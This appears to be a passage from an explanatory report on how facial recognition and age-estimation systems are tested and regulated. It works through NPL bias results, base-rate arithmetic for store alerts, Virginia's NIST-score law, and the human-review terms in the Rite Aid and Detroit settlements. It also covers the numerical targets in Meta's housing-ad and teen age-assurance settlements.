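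The replay was also easier than real life in some ways. All five days were sunny, and the researchers asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras. NPL didn't test whether officers would have caught the errors. NPL calls the study a "technology evaluation", so it falls somewhere between a laboratory test and full operational testing.

The clearest warning about headline scores comes from National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It tested software from the vendor Cognitec that British police use to search the Police National Database for faces in stored images. When researchers set no threshold and looked only at the top result, the software found the right person in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.9%. They then searched for people who weren't in the database, with a threshold of 0.8:

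| Person in the photo | Searches that wrongly returned a match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the false positives disappeared, but the software found only 91.9% of the people in the database. All these results came from the same software and generally good photos. The 99.9% figure alone would not have revealed a problem.

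Cognitec had also done well in NIST's testing, and in July 2024 ID Tech counted it among the vendors with "exceptional performances." The police may have been using an older algorithm than the one Cognitec submitted, which would make this another case where the score didn't apply to the installed product.

When police search a photo database, the people at risk are mainly those whose photos are in it, since a false match can make one of them a suspect. Writing on behalf of elected police commissioners, Preston, Lowe and colleagues said in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* that the findings revealed "a concerning in-built bias". The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, replied that it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. The test therefore seems to have influenced a purchase,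 but only after police were already using the older software.

### Most alerts can be wrong even when the error rate is low

Suppose a retail chain scans 200,000 shoppers a day and its system has a false positive rate of 0.1%. The system would produce about 200 false alerts a day, or 73,000 a year, even though its rate is right at the limit that British police guidance, cited by NPL, suggests staying below in most live deployments.

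Suppose that 40 of the day's shoppers are on the watchlist and the system catches 90% of them. It then produces 36 correct alerts and 200 false ones, so about 15% of alerts are right. If 400 listed people came in instead, about 64% of alerts would be right with the same software. The number of listed people who visit depends on the store and its watchlist, so no laboratory can measure it in advance.

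The buyer's settings matter just as much. The next table applies NPL's results for the Corsight software to the same 200,000 shoppers, 40 of them on the list:

| Threshold | Photos on watchlist | Listed shoppers caught | False alerts a day | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 18,000 | 38 of 40 | 241 | 13% |
| 50 | 18,000 | 37 of 40 | 105 | 26% |
| 55 | 18,000 | 36 of 40 | 35 | 50% |
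| 60 | 18,000 | 35 of 40 | 10 | 78% |
| 55 | 1,800 | 36 of 40 | 4 | 91% |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 would prevent over 200 false alerts a day and miss about three more listed people. Shortening the watchlist would help even more, as long as the same 40 people stayed on it. Both changes are free, and neither would affect the software's NIST score.

These estimates are probably too optimistic for a store like Rite Aid's. NPL used clear police photos for its watchlist, while Rite Aid's employees often added low-quality photos to theirs. The rates for the higher thresholds also come from very few false alerts, so they could easily be wrong by a large factor.

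### Laws that rely on NIST scores

In 2022, Virginia became the first state to limit police to face recognition technology that NIST had evaluated, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* required an algorithm to have "at least 98 percent true positives" on at least one relevant set of photos in a NIST report and to show "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. Approved vendors had to supply new NIST benchmarks every year.

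The 98% figure covers only true positives, which is a serious weakness because a system that finds 98% of the people it should can still flag many people it shouldn't. The law's other condition could have addressed racial differences in false positives, but the law didn't define "minimal".

*Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* criticizes the law for accepting a good result on a single set of photos. The state's purchasing office was stricter in practice. According to the Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025), every approved algorithm had reached 98% on at least five sets of photos in one-to-one tests or three in one-to-many tests.

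The directive's list of approved algorithms was based on one-to-many results with the threshold set to zero. At that setting, a search always returns its best candidate, even if the person isn't in the gallery, so the score doesn't measure false positives. The Cognitec software that wrongly returned matches for 9.9% of Black women in the British test scored 99.9% on the same kind of measure.

Virginia had some reason to choose this measure. Its police could use face recognition to generate leads but not to track people in public in real time, and they couldn't cite a match as grounds for a warrant. A detective who plans to check every candidate mostly wants to know whether the right person will appear among them. The measure would make much less sense for a store that confronts people as soon as it gets an alert.

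The directive addressed one of the gaps between laboratory tests and police use by telling police to confirm with the vendor that they were using the algorithm that had met the standard. But an automatic update could make that confirmation out of date unless police asked again after each update.

Virginia's experiment produced little information. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no police department had reported using the technology in 2023 or 2024. But three of the 154 departments surveyed said they had used it. Two had withheld their reports to protect investigations, as the law allowed, and the third didn't know it had to report. Departments that didn't use face recognition most often said they lacked the money or had never considered it.

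The law expired on July 1, 2026, as the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) had noted it would. For campus police, an older rule from 2021 then returned, according to the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*. That rule forbids them to buy or use face recognition, whatever its NIST score, unless another statute expressly allows it.

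A NIST score can still have some legal use. If an algorithm does badly on clear photos, it's unlikely to do well on blurry ones, so requiring a minimum score is a sensible way to exclude weak products. A score can also help show that a vendor's advertising is false, as in the FTC's case against the software company IntelliVision. But it can't establish that a particular police force or store uses an algorithm safely.

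Washington State's 2020 law on government use of face recognition, Senate Bill 6280, requires agencies to make their vendors let outsiders run independent tests for accuracy and for unfair differences between groups. If testers find a serious difference, the vendor has to make a plan to reduce it. Outside testers could examine a product that NIST had never tested, or check a vendor's claims about a new version. But the law lets the vendor choose the technical means of access, and access to the software doesn't give testers the agency's cameras or watchlist. The agency still has to do that part of the testing itself, and the law requires it to test a system in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people.

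## Does requiring a person to review each match prevent errors?

Rite Aid already had a form of human review. It told store employees to act on a face recognition alert only if they believed the match was correct, according to the FTC's complaint. Employees still confronted many innocent shoppers.

A review rule therefore has to say more than "a person must check". The order against Rite Aid and a 2024 settlement with the city of Detroit both try to do this. Between them, they deal with:

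- training for the people who check matches
- their authority to overrule the system
- a second source of evidence, such as an identity document or a witness
- a record of what they decided.

### Rite Aid's "bad match" reports

Rite Aid's first system had no way to record whether an alert was correct. The second let employees mark an alert as a "Bad Match" or note what they had done about it, such as asking the shopper to leave. Company policy required them to do this for every alert, but Rite Aid didn't enforce the policy, and employees recorded nothing for about two thirds of alerts.

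The reports that employees did file often changed nothing. Rejecting a match protected one shopper, but the same photo kept causing false alerts elsewhere. In November 2019, employees in Norfolk, Virginia, added a photo that produced hundreds of alerts, mostly in or near Detroit, New York and Philadelphia. Employees reported over 100 bad matches for it, but Rite Aid kept the photo in the system, and some employees barred people from stores because of its matches. For the Bronx photo that kept producing alerts in Los Angeles, employees recorded an outcome for less than 3% of alerts, and every recorded outcome was a bad match.

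Employees also had little to help them judge whether a match was correct. They were supposed to get one or two hours of training, but Rite Aid almost never checked that they did. The training materials mostly explained how to use the app and add photos, and never explained how to compare two faces. Rite Aid didn't require employees to check a shopper's identification before making the shopper leave. It told them to call out the name on the watchlist entry instead, but by July 2020 most entries had no name. Employees recorded thousands of cases in which they asked someone to leave because of a match to an entry without a name.

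Human judgment sometimes made things worse. When alerts told employees only to observe a shopper or offer customer service, employees recorded more instances of asking the shopper to leave than of observing them.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* addressed most of these failures. The yearly training had to cover how to judge whether a match was wrong, as well as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Rite Aid also had to review its operators' actions at least once a year and bar anyone whose use of the system increased the risk to shoppers. At least once a month, it had to look for photos linked to two or more wrong outputs and remove them. Under that rule, Rite Aid would have had to remove the Norfolk photo within about a month of its second reported bad match.

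But the order didn't expressly require employees to check identification, or any other evidence, before they confronted someone. Its recording duty was also ambiguous. For each output, Rite Aid had to document "any Respondent's determination of whether the Output is Inaccurate". That could mean Rite Aid had to judge every alert, or only that it had to record the judgments it made. Courts read these orders much like contracts, so under the second reading, skipping two thirds of alerts might not have broken this clause.

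### What Detroit agreed to

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after face recognition software flagged him as a shoplifting suspect. White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change how its police use the technology. The ACLU of Michigan, which represented Williams, counts three wrongful arrests of this kind in Detroit, all of Black people.

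The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) contains the settlement terms. The court dismissed the lawsuit but kept the power to enforce the settlement until June 2028. The city didn't admit liability.

Under the settlement, a match is only a tip, and several people have to act before it can lead to an arrest:

1. An examiner checks that the case involves a serious violent crime or a home invasion, and that the photo is good enough to search. Shoplifting doesn't qualify.
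2. If the examiner finds a possible match, a second examiner and a supervisor have to agree and sign.
3. Detectives look for independent, reliable evidence that the person committed the crime.
4. Two commanding officers review the case and approve or deny the arrest or warrant request in writing.

Detectives can't treat a lineup as independent evidence that a face recognition match is correct. The software looks for people who resemble the suspect, so when it picks the wrong person, a witness may well make the same mistake. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls this a "rigged lineup" and says the practice led to each of the wrongful arrests. Detroit police now need other evidence before they hold a lineup. The officer who runs it must not know which person is the suspect, and nobody may tell the witness that face recognition was involved.

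The settlement also gives reviewers more information than Rite Aid's employees had. The examiner's report has to show the original photo and any edits, list problems such as poor lighting, and give the number and dates of other photos of the same person in the database. The number and dates can help reviewers spot a weak match, because if the software returned one old photo of a man but not several newer ones, the resemblance may be a coincidence.

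Detectives and supervisors in the precinct units that use face recognition had a year to complete training. The training had to cover the software's lower accuracy for people with darker skin.

The police department also had 180 days to audit the arrests and warrants from February 2017 to August 2023 that followed a face recognition lead. For each one, auditors have to record whether police held a lineup and what independent evidence they had. If they had no independent evidence, the department has to tell the prosecutor. The audit is valuable because it could help people whom the police have already arrested. But the department's own Civil Rights Division conducts it, and the audit clause doesn't require the department to publish the results or send them to the court or to Williams's lawyers.

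The regular reports have a similar gap, because the department doesn't have to say how often a second examiner rejected a match or a commanding officer refused an arrest. Every week, it has to tell a civilian board how many searches it ran, for which crimes, and how many produced leads. It also has to report confirmed violations and publish a yearly evaluation. The signed forms should contain much of the missing information, but nobody has to add it up.

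### How well people check faces

Most people are worse at comparing strangers' faces than they might expect, and knowing the software's answer can change their own. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) showed 376 volunteers pairs of faces and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers said came from a computer or from another human. The labels carried no information, because each pair was labeled "same person" for about half of the volunteers who saw labels and "different people" for the rest.

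| Label on the pair | Different people accepted as a match | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |

The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before calling a pair a match, but didn't make them noticeably worse at telling faces apart. The effect was almost the same whether volunteers thought the labels came from a computer or a human. An earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann also found that labels sway people's answers.

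The bottom row is the relevant one for a shop, where employees see only pairs that the software has already called a match. The retail chain in the earlier example had a system that produced 36 correct alerts and 200 false ones a day. If its employees performed like these volunteers, they would accept 26 of the correct alerts and 50 of the false ones. Each day, review would spare 150 innocent people, but employees would still confront about two innocent people for every listed one and would let 10 listed people go.

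Results in practice could be better or worse than in the study. The researchers chose difficult pairs, but the volunteers had as much time as they wanted and did not have to decide while a suspected thief walked toward them.

A newer experiment, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), tested people on the mistakes that current software makes. The researchers took four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy and found pairs of different people that each algorithm would wrongly match. They then showed 801 untrained reviewers 12 pairs each, nine of them false matches, without telling them what the software had decided.

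Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the loosest threshold and 21% at the strictest. A strict threshold removes the obvious false matches, so the remaining ones are more convincing to people too. Reviewers also accepted only 67% of the true matches.

Strict thresholds make human oversight harder, as Edakoth and colleagues warn, but that isn't a reason to loosen them, because the threshold reduces false matches far more than reviewers do. A million comparisons of different people would produce about 1,000 false matches at the loosest threshold and 10 at the strictest. If reviewers missed 8.5% of the 1,000 and 21% of the 10, about 85 false matches would get past them at the loosest threshold and about 2 at the strictest.

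In the experiment, reviewers' error rates also varied almost twofold between algorithms. If that difference is real, a buyer comparing two products with equally good laboratory scores could pick the one whose mistakes are harder for people to catch. However, each algorithm contributed only three false matches at each setting, so a few unusual faces could explain much of the difference.

All of the photos in this experiment were sharp and well lit, unlike many of Rite Aid's. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) notes that few researchers have systematically studied how low resolution affects how well people recognize faces. Poor images may also make people rely more on the software. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* reports an experiment in which 150 people reviewed an algorithm's answers, some for ordinary photos and some for faces with digitally added masks.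 The algorithm's answers influenced people more when masks hid part of the face.

Trained staff may do better than volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed research on other kinds of AI advice and found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In all four without it, experts did work that matched their real jobs. Many of the studies that found bias used online workers who had no stake in the answer. Detroit's examiners are probably more like the experts, and Rite Aid's store employees are probably more like the online workers.

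### Can a review rule make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argues that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Evidence suggests that they often can't. When they can't, Green argues, the policies themselves do harm by giving agencies a false sense of security about faulty tools and letting vendors and agencies escape responsibility when something goes wrong. One of Green's examples is the Detroit arrest.

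Rite Aid's case fits the argument. Its second vendor's alerts labeled each result a "PROBABLE match" and included the line "Discretion is advised." That left the decision to a store employee with no training in comparing faces. The vendor could blame the employee for a wrongful accusation, and Rite Aid could point to its policy of acting only on matches that employees believed.

The reviewers could be tested too. In the 2026 experiment, even untrained people caught about 80% of the false matches at the strictest setting. Edakoth and colleagues expect trained examiners to catch more, and want buyers to measure how well people and software perform together before choosing a product.

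Green would accept much of this. Green's proposal would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and then win public approval, before using the algorithm. So the disagreement is mostly about what should happen when there is no such evidence. A typical review rule lets the agency go ahead as long as somebody checks the output, while Green would make it wait.

Rite Aid's order came close to requiring a combined test of the software and the employees who reviewed its matches. The accuracy tests had to replicate real conditions, including "the roles of Operators", and check the system's answers against other evidence, such as government identification. But the required error rate was for wrong "outputs", which the order defines as results generated by the machine. Rite Aid could have reported how often the software was wrong without measuring how often its employees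 caught the mistakes.

### What an inspector could check from records

Some parts of a review duty are easy to verify. The software can log every alert, so an inspector can compare that log with the employees' verdicts. At Rite Aid, this comparison would have shown that most alerts had no verdict. An inspector can also check whether the company removed photos that repeatedly produced bad matches.

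A second source of evidence also leaves a record. Detroit's form has boxes for DNA matches, fingerprint hits, phone records and witness statements. An auditor can ask for the document that supports each ticked box and check whether police had it before the arrest.

Training records are weaker evidence because they show who attended but not whether those people learned to compare faces. Reviewers' authority to overrule the system is even harder to verify, because a manager can discourage them from using it even when a policy grants it.

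The overrule rate, the share of matches that reviewers reject, measures how often people use that authority, but Green warns that overrides are weak evidence of good oversight. In the retail example, with 36 correct and 200 false alerts a day, employees who performed like the 2020 volunteers would reject 68% of alerts. If ten times as many listed people came in, the same employees would reject only 45%, although their judgment hadn't changed. A high rate can also mean that employees are dismissing correct matches.

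A rate close to zero is more informative, at least when other evidence shows that the software makes many mistakes. If a system repeatedly identifies the same person in New York and Los Angeles on the same day and employees never report a bad match, the employees probably aren't checking the matches.

Planted test cases would measure reviewers' accuracy directly. The company, or preferably an outsider, would slip pairs of photos with known answers into the normal flow of alerts and count the mistakes. The 2026 experiment did much the same with volunteers, and an order could require such tests for the employees who review alerts. The test needs both true and false matches, because a reviewer could get a perfect score on false matches alone by rejecting everything.

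A test of reviewers also needs enough cases. If reviewers accept 21 of 100 planted false matches, their real error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%. Few store employees would see 100 planted alerts in a year, so a retailer would have to pool results across stores, which could hide a few very careless reviewers. The planted alerts would have to look like real ones, or employees would take extra care only when they spotted a test. The software would also have to reveal the test as soon as an employee accepted a planted match, before anyone approached a customer.

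## What happens when a decree sets numerical limits?

Two settlements with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, contain numerical limits, while the Rite Aid order apparently set no maximum error rate. In 2022, Meta agreed with the Justice Department to limit how far the audience for a housing ad could differ, by sex and race, from the people eligible to see it. In 2026, Meta agreed with state attorneys general to limit how often it mistakes teenagers for adults.

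### How Meta balanced its housing ads

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. According to its page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the department alleged that the algorithms that choose which Facebook users see housing ads relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. Meta denied wrongdoing, settled, and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act at the time.

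A 2019 settlement between Meta and the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, had already limited the options advertisers could use to target housing ads. But *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen et al., 2025) cites an outside audit that still found demographic bias in two of Meta's tools for selecting audiences. Meta's software also helps determine who sees an ad, and it can favor one group even when the advertiser's choices are neutral.

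The 2022 settlement therefore set limits on the outcome. It used a measure called "variance", which Meta calculates separately for sex and race:

1. Meta identifies the eligible audience, meaning users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen at least one ad on Meta in the past 30 days.
2. It works out what share of the ads recently shown to those users went to each group.
3. It works out what share of this ad's impressions went to each group. An impression is one showing of an ad to one user.
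4. It adds up the differences between the two sets of shares and divides by two.

Suppose the eligible shares are 60% White, 15% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other, and the ad's actual shares are 68%, 10%, 13% and 9%. The differences are 8, 5, 2 and 1 points, so the variance is 8%. Meta would have to redirect 8% of the ad's impressions to make the two sets match. (Statisticians use the word "variance" for something else.)

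To bring this number down, Meta built the Variance Reduction System, which changes the bids in its ad auctions. In each auction, Meta calculates a total for every competing ad by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click, and then adding a score for the ad's quality. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 10, a 2% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.05. Its total is 0.25, and it loses to a rival with 0.28. If the system raises the bid by 20%, the total becomes 0.29 and the housing ad wins.

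The part of the system that chooses whether to raise or lower a bid doesn't receive the user's race or sex. It uses the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the user to predict which change would reduce the variance. To measure variance, Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from their surname and ZIP code.

### Targets that rose in stages

Meta had to keep the variance within 10% for a minimum share of housing ads, not all of them, and within 5% for a smaller share. The parties agreed on the numbers in January 2023, and the court adopted them as an order. The U.S. Department of Justice said at the time that it had concluded the system would "substantially reduce" the differences.

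The targets rose in April, August and December 2023 and then stayed the same until the settlement ended. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and later editions from March 2024 and October 2024 give the results. Guidehouse is the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance. The table covers ads with at least 300 impressions:

| Share of housing ads with variance | Target, Jan–Apr 2023 | Result | Target, Sep–Dec 2023 | Result | Result, May–Aug 2024 |
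|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10%, by sex | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Within 5%, by sex | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| Within 10%, by race | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Within 5%, by race | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target in these periods and a separate, slightly stricter set for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. Guidehouse also verified compliance for January to April 2024.

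None of Meta's results from early 2023 would have met the year-end targets, so Meta had to improve them within months, and it did. It might have done so without targets, but the margins suggest that the targets put some pressure on the company. For race at the 10% limit, Meta beat its target by 5.9 points in the first period and by only 1.2 points at the end of the year.

Meta's results for race kept improving in 2024, although the targets had stopped rising. The figures may not be fully comparable, because Meta planned to start counting ads that had begun in an earlier period.

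The final targets still allowed a lot of imbalance. Meta could comply even if about one in five housing ads had a variance above 10% by race, and more than two in five had a variance above 5%.

### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, the Justice Department consented, and Meta paid the firm. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse totals for each housing ad, broken down by sex and estimated race. Guidehouse recalculated the results and found a 0.0% difference from Meta's for every target.

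That agreement is weak evidence because both companies had applied the same formula to the same totals. Comparing their results could reveal an arithmetic mistake or a false summary, but not whether Meta had counted the impressions correctly. Imana and colleagues point out that the reviewer had no access to Meta's internal data and ran no test ads.

In its other, more revealing check, Guidehouse made up a million users and 1,000 housing ads, had Meta run them through parts of its process, and compared Meta's output with its own. While looking into the results, Meta discovered that a software fault had made some of its real samples too small. Meta measures each eligible audience from a sample of up to 6,000 users. In data from the last five weeks of 2023, about 10% of samples contained fewer than three quarters of the users requested.

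Guidehouse estimated that the fault could have inflated Meta's results by at most 0.13 points. Meta's narrowest margin was 1.2 points, so it still passed. But recalculating the totals would not have exposed the fault, and Meta apparently hadn't noticed it before the reviewer's test.

In estimating the effect of the fault, Guidehouse treated samples of more than 385 users as large enough. A simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of about five percentage points, as wide as the stricter limit on variance, so chance alone could make a perfectly balanced ad appear close to the limit. A test needs to be more precise than the limit it checks. Most samples were much larger, though, so this probably made little difference to the overall results.

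Privacy protections had a larger effect on the measurements. Meta adds random noise to its race estimates so that nobody can work out an individual's race from the totals. In Guidehouse's 2023 test on made-up data, the noise reduced the share of ads within the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%, though the made-up ads exaggerated this drop because many of them were close to the limit. For one ad, 30 runs on identical data gave variances from 2.9% to 26.3%.

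The noise usually made Meta's results look worse, so it gives little reason to doubt the finding that Meta complied. But "80.1% of ads within 10%" means little without the measurement method, because a company could improve its score by changing the noise, the sample size or the way it estimates race. The Justice Department and Meta sensibly included the noise and the sampling when they agreed on the targets.

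### What the housing targets left out

Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of the system. They bought pairs of identical ads on Meta, one with the system and one without. The system reduced variance, but it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The official reviewer had no way to notice this, because Meta didn't have to send it cost information.

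The researchers also found weaknesses in the settlement's terms. The targets counted impressions rather than people. Suppose an ad gets 500 impressions from 500 different men and 500 from 100 women who each see it five times. If the eligible audience is half women, the variance is zero, although five times as many men saw the ad.

Each ad also counted equally, however many people saw it. If 90 small ads with 1,000 impressions each are within the limit and 10 large ads with a million each exceed it, 90% of ads pass, but about 99% of impressions come from ads that failed. Meta could also have met the targets by "leveling down", which means showing an ad less often to the favored group without showing it more often to anyone else.

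These examples show what the terms allowed, and they don't prove that Meta took advantage of all of them. But the higher costs were real, and Imana and colleagues argue that they were avoidable. They tried an alternative that splits an ad's budget, and it reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost to advertisers. The problem therefore seems to be which outcomes the settlement measured and how Meta chose to meet the targets, more than the use of targets itself.

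### The public record stops before the settlement did

The settlement with Meta ended on June 27, 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice lists five compliance reports on its case page, the latest covering May to August 2024. The department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* (2025) was last updated on January 24, 2025.

Meta had to report every four months until the settlement ended, so there should be about five more reports, but none seems to be public. There also seems to be no public statement about whether Meta met its targets in the last 22 months of the settlement, or whether it still uses the system for housing ads now that the settlement has expired.

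Meta may well have kept the system. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) called the first compliance report an important step, and the company later extended the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement didn't cover. But the settlement no longer requires Meta to meet the targets, and outsiders can no longer check whether it does.

### A limit on mistaking teenagers for adults

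Thirty-three states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed Instagram and Facebook in ways that drove compulsive use by young people and had misled the public about the risks. The trial began on August 18, 2026. Eight days later, 51 attorneys general, including those of some territories, announced a settlement, and a federal judge in California entered it as a consent judgment the same day. Meta denies the allegations.

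The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) reports that users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and that only a parent can lift either one. Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years.

These protections don't help a 14-year-old whom Meta believes to be 20. The settlement therefore requires Meta to estimate or verify users' ages ("age assurance") and limits how often it can be wrong. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*, the false positive rate is the share of users aged 13 to 17 whom Meta wrongly identifies or predicts to be 18 or older, excluding cases in which users circumvented the method.

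A "positive" here means that Meta judges someone to be an adult, so a false positive under the Meta settlement leaves a teenager without the protections. At Rite Aid, a false positive could lead to a false accusation.

The ceilings depend on the user's age and on whether Meta buys the method from a vendor or builds its own. The last column shows how many mistakes each ceiling allows for every million users in the age band:

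| Age band | Method | Deadline | Ceiling | Mistakes allowed per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–15 | Bought | Year 1 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 13–15 | Meta's own | Year 1 | 7% | 70,000 |
| 13–15 | Meta's own | Year 2 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 16–17 | Bought | Year 1 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 16–17 | Meta's own | Year 1 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 16–17 | Meta's own | Year 2 | 10% | 100,000 |

With a million users in each age band, the methods Meta buys could classify 130,000 teenagers as adults and stay within the limits. Meta's own methods could misclassify 210,000 in the first year and 150,000 in the second. For the younger teenagers, Meta's own methods never have to become as accurate as the ones it buys.

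### Why Meta might still prefer to buy

An accredited third party has to test every age-assurance method each year, whether Meta bought it or built it. Under the settlement, if a bought method has a current certificate, Meta is presumed to comply with the age-assurance section for the users it checks that way. The presumption doesn't cover methods Meta built, and Meta has to supervise those continuously to make sure they work.

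The presumption has conditions. Meta has to:

- follow the vendor's specifications and use the settings that the tester used
- avoid interfering with the method
- not willfully ignore conditions that make it less effective
- give the testers complete and accurate information.

So Meta can't rely on a certificate for one setting while using another, as a store can with a vendor's NIST score.

The certificate could still be misleading if the tester's volunteers differ from Meta's users. A teenager sitting in a testing center under good light is an easier case than one holding a cracked phone in a dark bedroom. Meta might lose the presumption if it knows that a method works badly in the dark and does nothing, but it probably keeps the presumption if it never finds out.

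### How many users a tester needs

A fixed ceiling makes it possible to work out how large a test has to be. For a random sample, the usual formula for the number of people is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

Here p is the expected error rate, m is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For an error rate near 3% and a margin of one percentage point, the calculation is 3.84 × 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,100 users. The same margin takes more people when the error rate is higher:

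| Expected error rate | Users needed for a margin of one point |
|---|---|
| 3% | about 1,100 |
| 5% | about 1,800 |
| 7% | about 2,500 |
| 10% | about 3,500 |
| 14% | about 4,600 |

Testing a service with 100 million teenagers takes about as many people as testing one with a million. For a company of Meta's size, the cost should be trivial. A much smaller test would be nearly useless. If a tester finds 3 mistakes among 100 teenagers, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to above 8%.

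Even a test with 1,100 users can't settle a close case. A measured rate of exactly 3% means that the true rate is probably between 2% and 4%, so the method may still exceed the ceiling. If a method passes whenever its measured rate is 3% or less, one with a true rate of 3.5% would pass about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 2.5% would fail about 14% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 3%, a regulator would have to accept no more than about 24 mistakes, or just over 2%.

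A ceiling therefore needs rules about who gets the benefit of the doubt and about repeat tests. If a company can take the test five times and submit the best result, the method with a true rate of 3.5% has about a 63% chance of passing at least once.

Finding the right users is harder than finding enough of them. The tester has to know each person's true age, which Meta often doesn't. The method has to catch teenagers who have told Meta that they are adults, but those teenagers have good reason not to volunteer for a study that checks their birth certificates. A sample of 1,100 honest volunteers could therefore produce a precise estimate that doesn't measure how well the method catches teenagers who lie about their age.

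### What the ceilings leave out

The largest omission from the 3% ceiling is circumvention. Suppose a million 13- to 15-year-olds use a platform and 100,000 of them fool the age check, perhaps by using an older sibling's face or identity card. The method wrongly judges 3% of the other 900,000, or 27,000 people, to be adults. In total, 127,000 teenagers, or 12.7%, are on the platform as adults, but the method still meets the ceiling.

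A rule can leave circumvention out of its limit on errors and set a separate standard for it. One reason to do this is that a vendor can measure how often its software misjudges a face, while the amount of cheating depends on how determined teenagers are and which tricks are spreading that month. New York's rules under its SAFE for Kids Act require age-checking methods to detect 98% of circumvention attempts, according to ComplexDiscovery, and are due to take effect on January 25, 2027.

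The false positive rate also doesn't count adults whom Meta mistakes for teenagers. A method that classified everyone as under 18 would have a perfect rate of 0%. Meta has a commercial reason not to go that far, but it could meet the ceilings by making many young adults prove their age.

Suppose software estimates age from a selfie, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. If Meta accepts anyone who looks 18 or older, about 34% of people who have just turned 17 will pass as adults. If it accepts only people who look 21 or older, that falls to about 5%, but about two thirds of people who have just turned 20 will fail and need another way to prove their age. A store faces a similar choice when it sets a face recognition threshold, except that here a strict setting burdens young adults.

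An average can also hide large differences between groups. Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote in 2025 that software that estimates age from faces is more likely to misjudge people of color, trans and nonbinary people, and people whose disabilities affect their appearance. A method that misjudged 12% of a group making up a tenth of younger teenagers, and 2% of the other younger teenagers, would meet the 3% ceiling exactly.

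### Children under 13

The settlement has different rules for children under 13, who aren't allowed on the platforms. Within a year, Meta has to build and test a prototype model that predicts which users are under 13. Meta must use its "best efforts" to match or beat the lowest false positive rate that a qualifying commercial method has achieved. A false positive here is presumably a user aged 13 or older whom the model classifies as under 13.

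Unlike a fixed number, a target tied to the best commercial method gets stricter as the technology improves. But "best efforts" is a much weaker duty than a ceiling, because Meta can miss the target and still comply if it tried hard enough. The two sides could argue for a long time about what counts as hard enough.

Meta also sets its own targets for enforcement against under-13 accounts in the second and third years. The targets must be "reasonably achievable", and Meta must explain any shortfall to the auditor. Each year it must certify how many such accounts it has acted against, and the auditor checks how it counted them. The count shows how active Meta has been, but is little evidence of how accurate it was. If Meta removes a million accounts, 100,000 young children could remain, or 10 million, and some of the removed accounts could belong to adults.

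The duty to build the model could also end, because it depends on the states' promise not to sue over the children's data Meta needs for the model, and on the FTC continuing to apply its current enforcement policy on children's privacy.

### An auditor who can see the raw data

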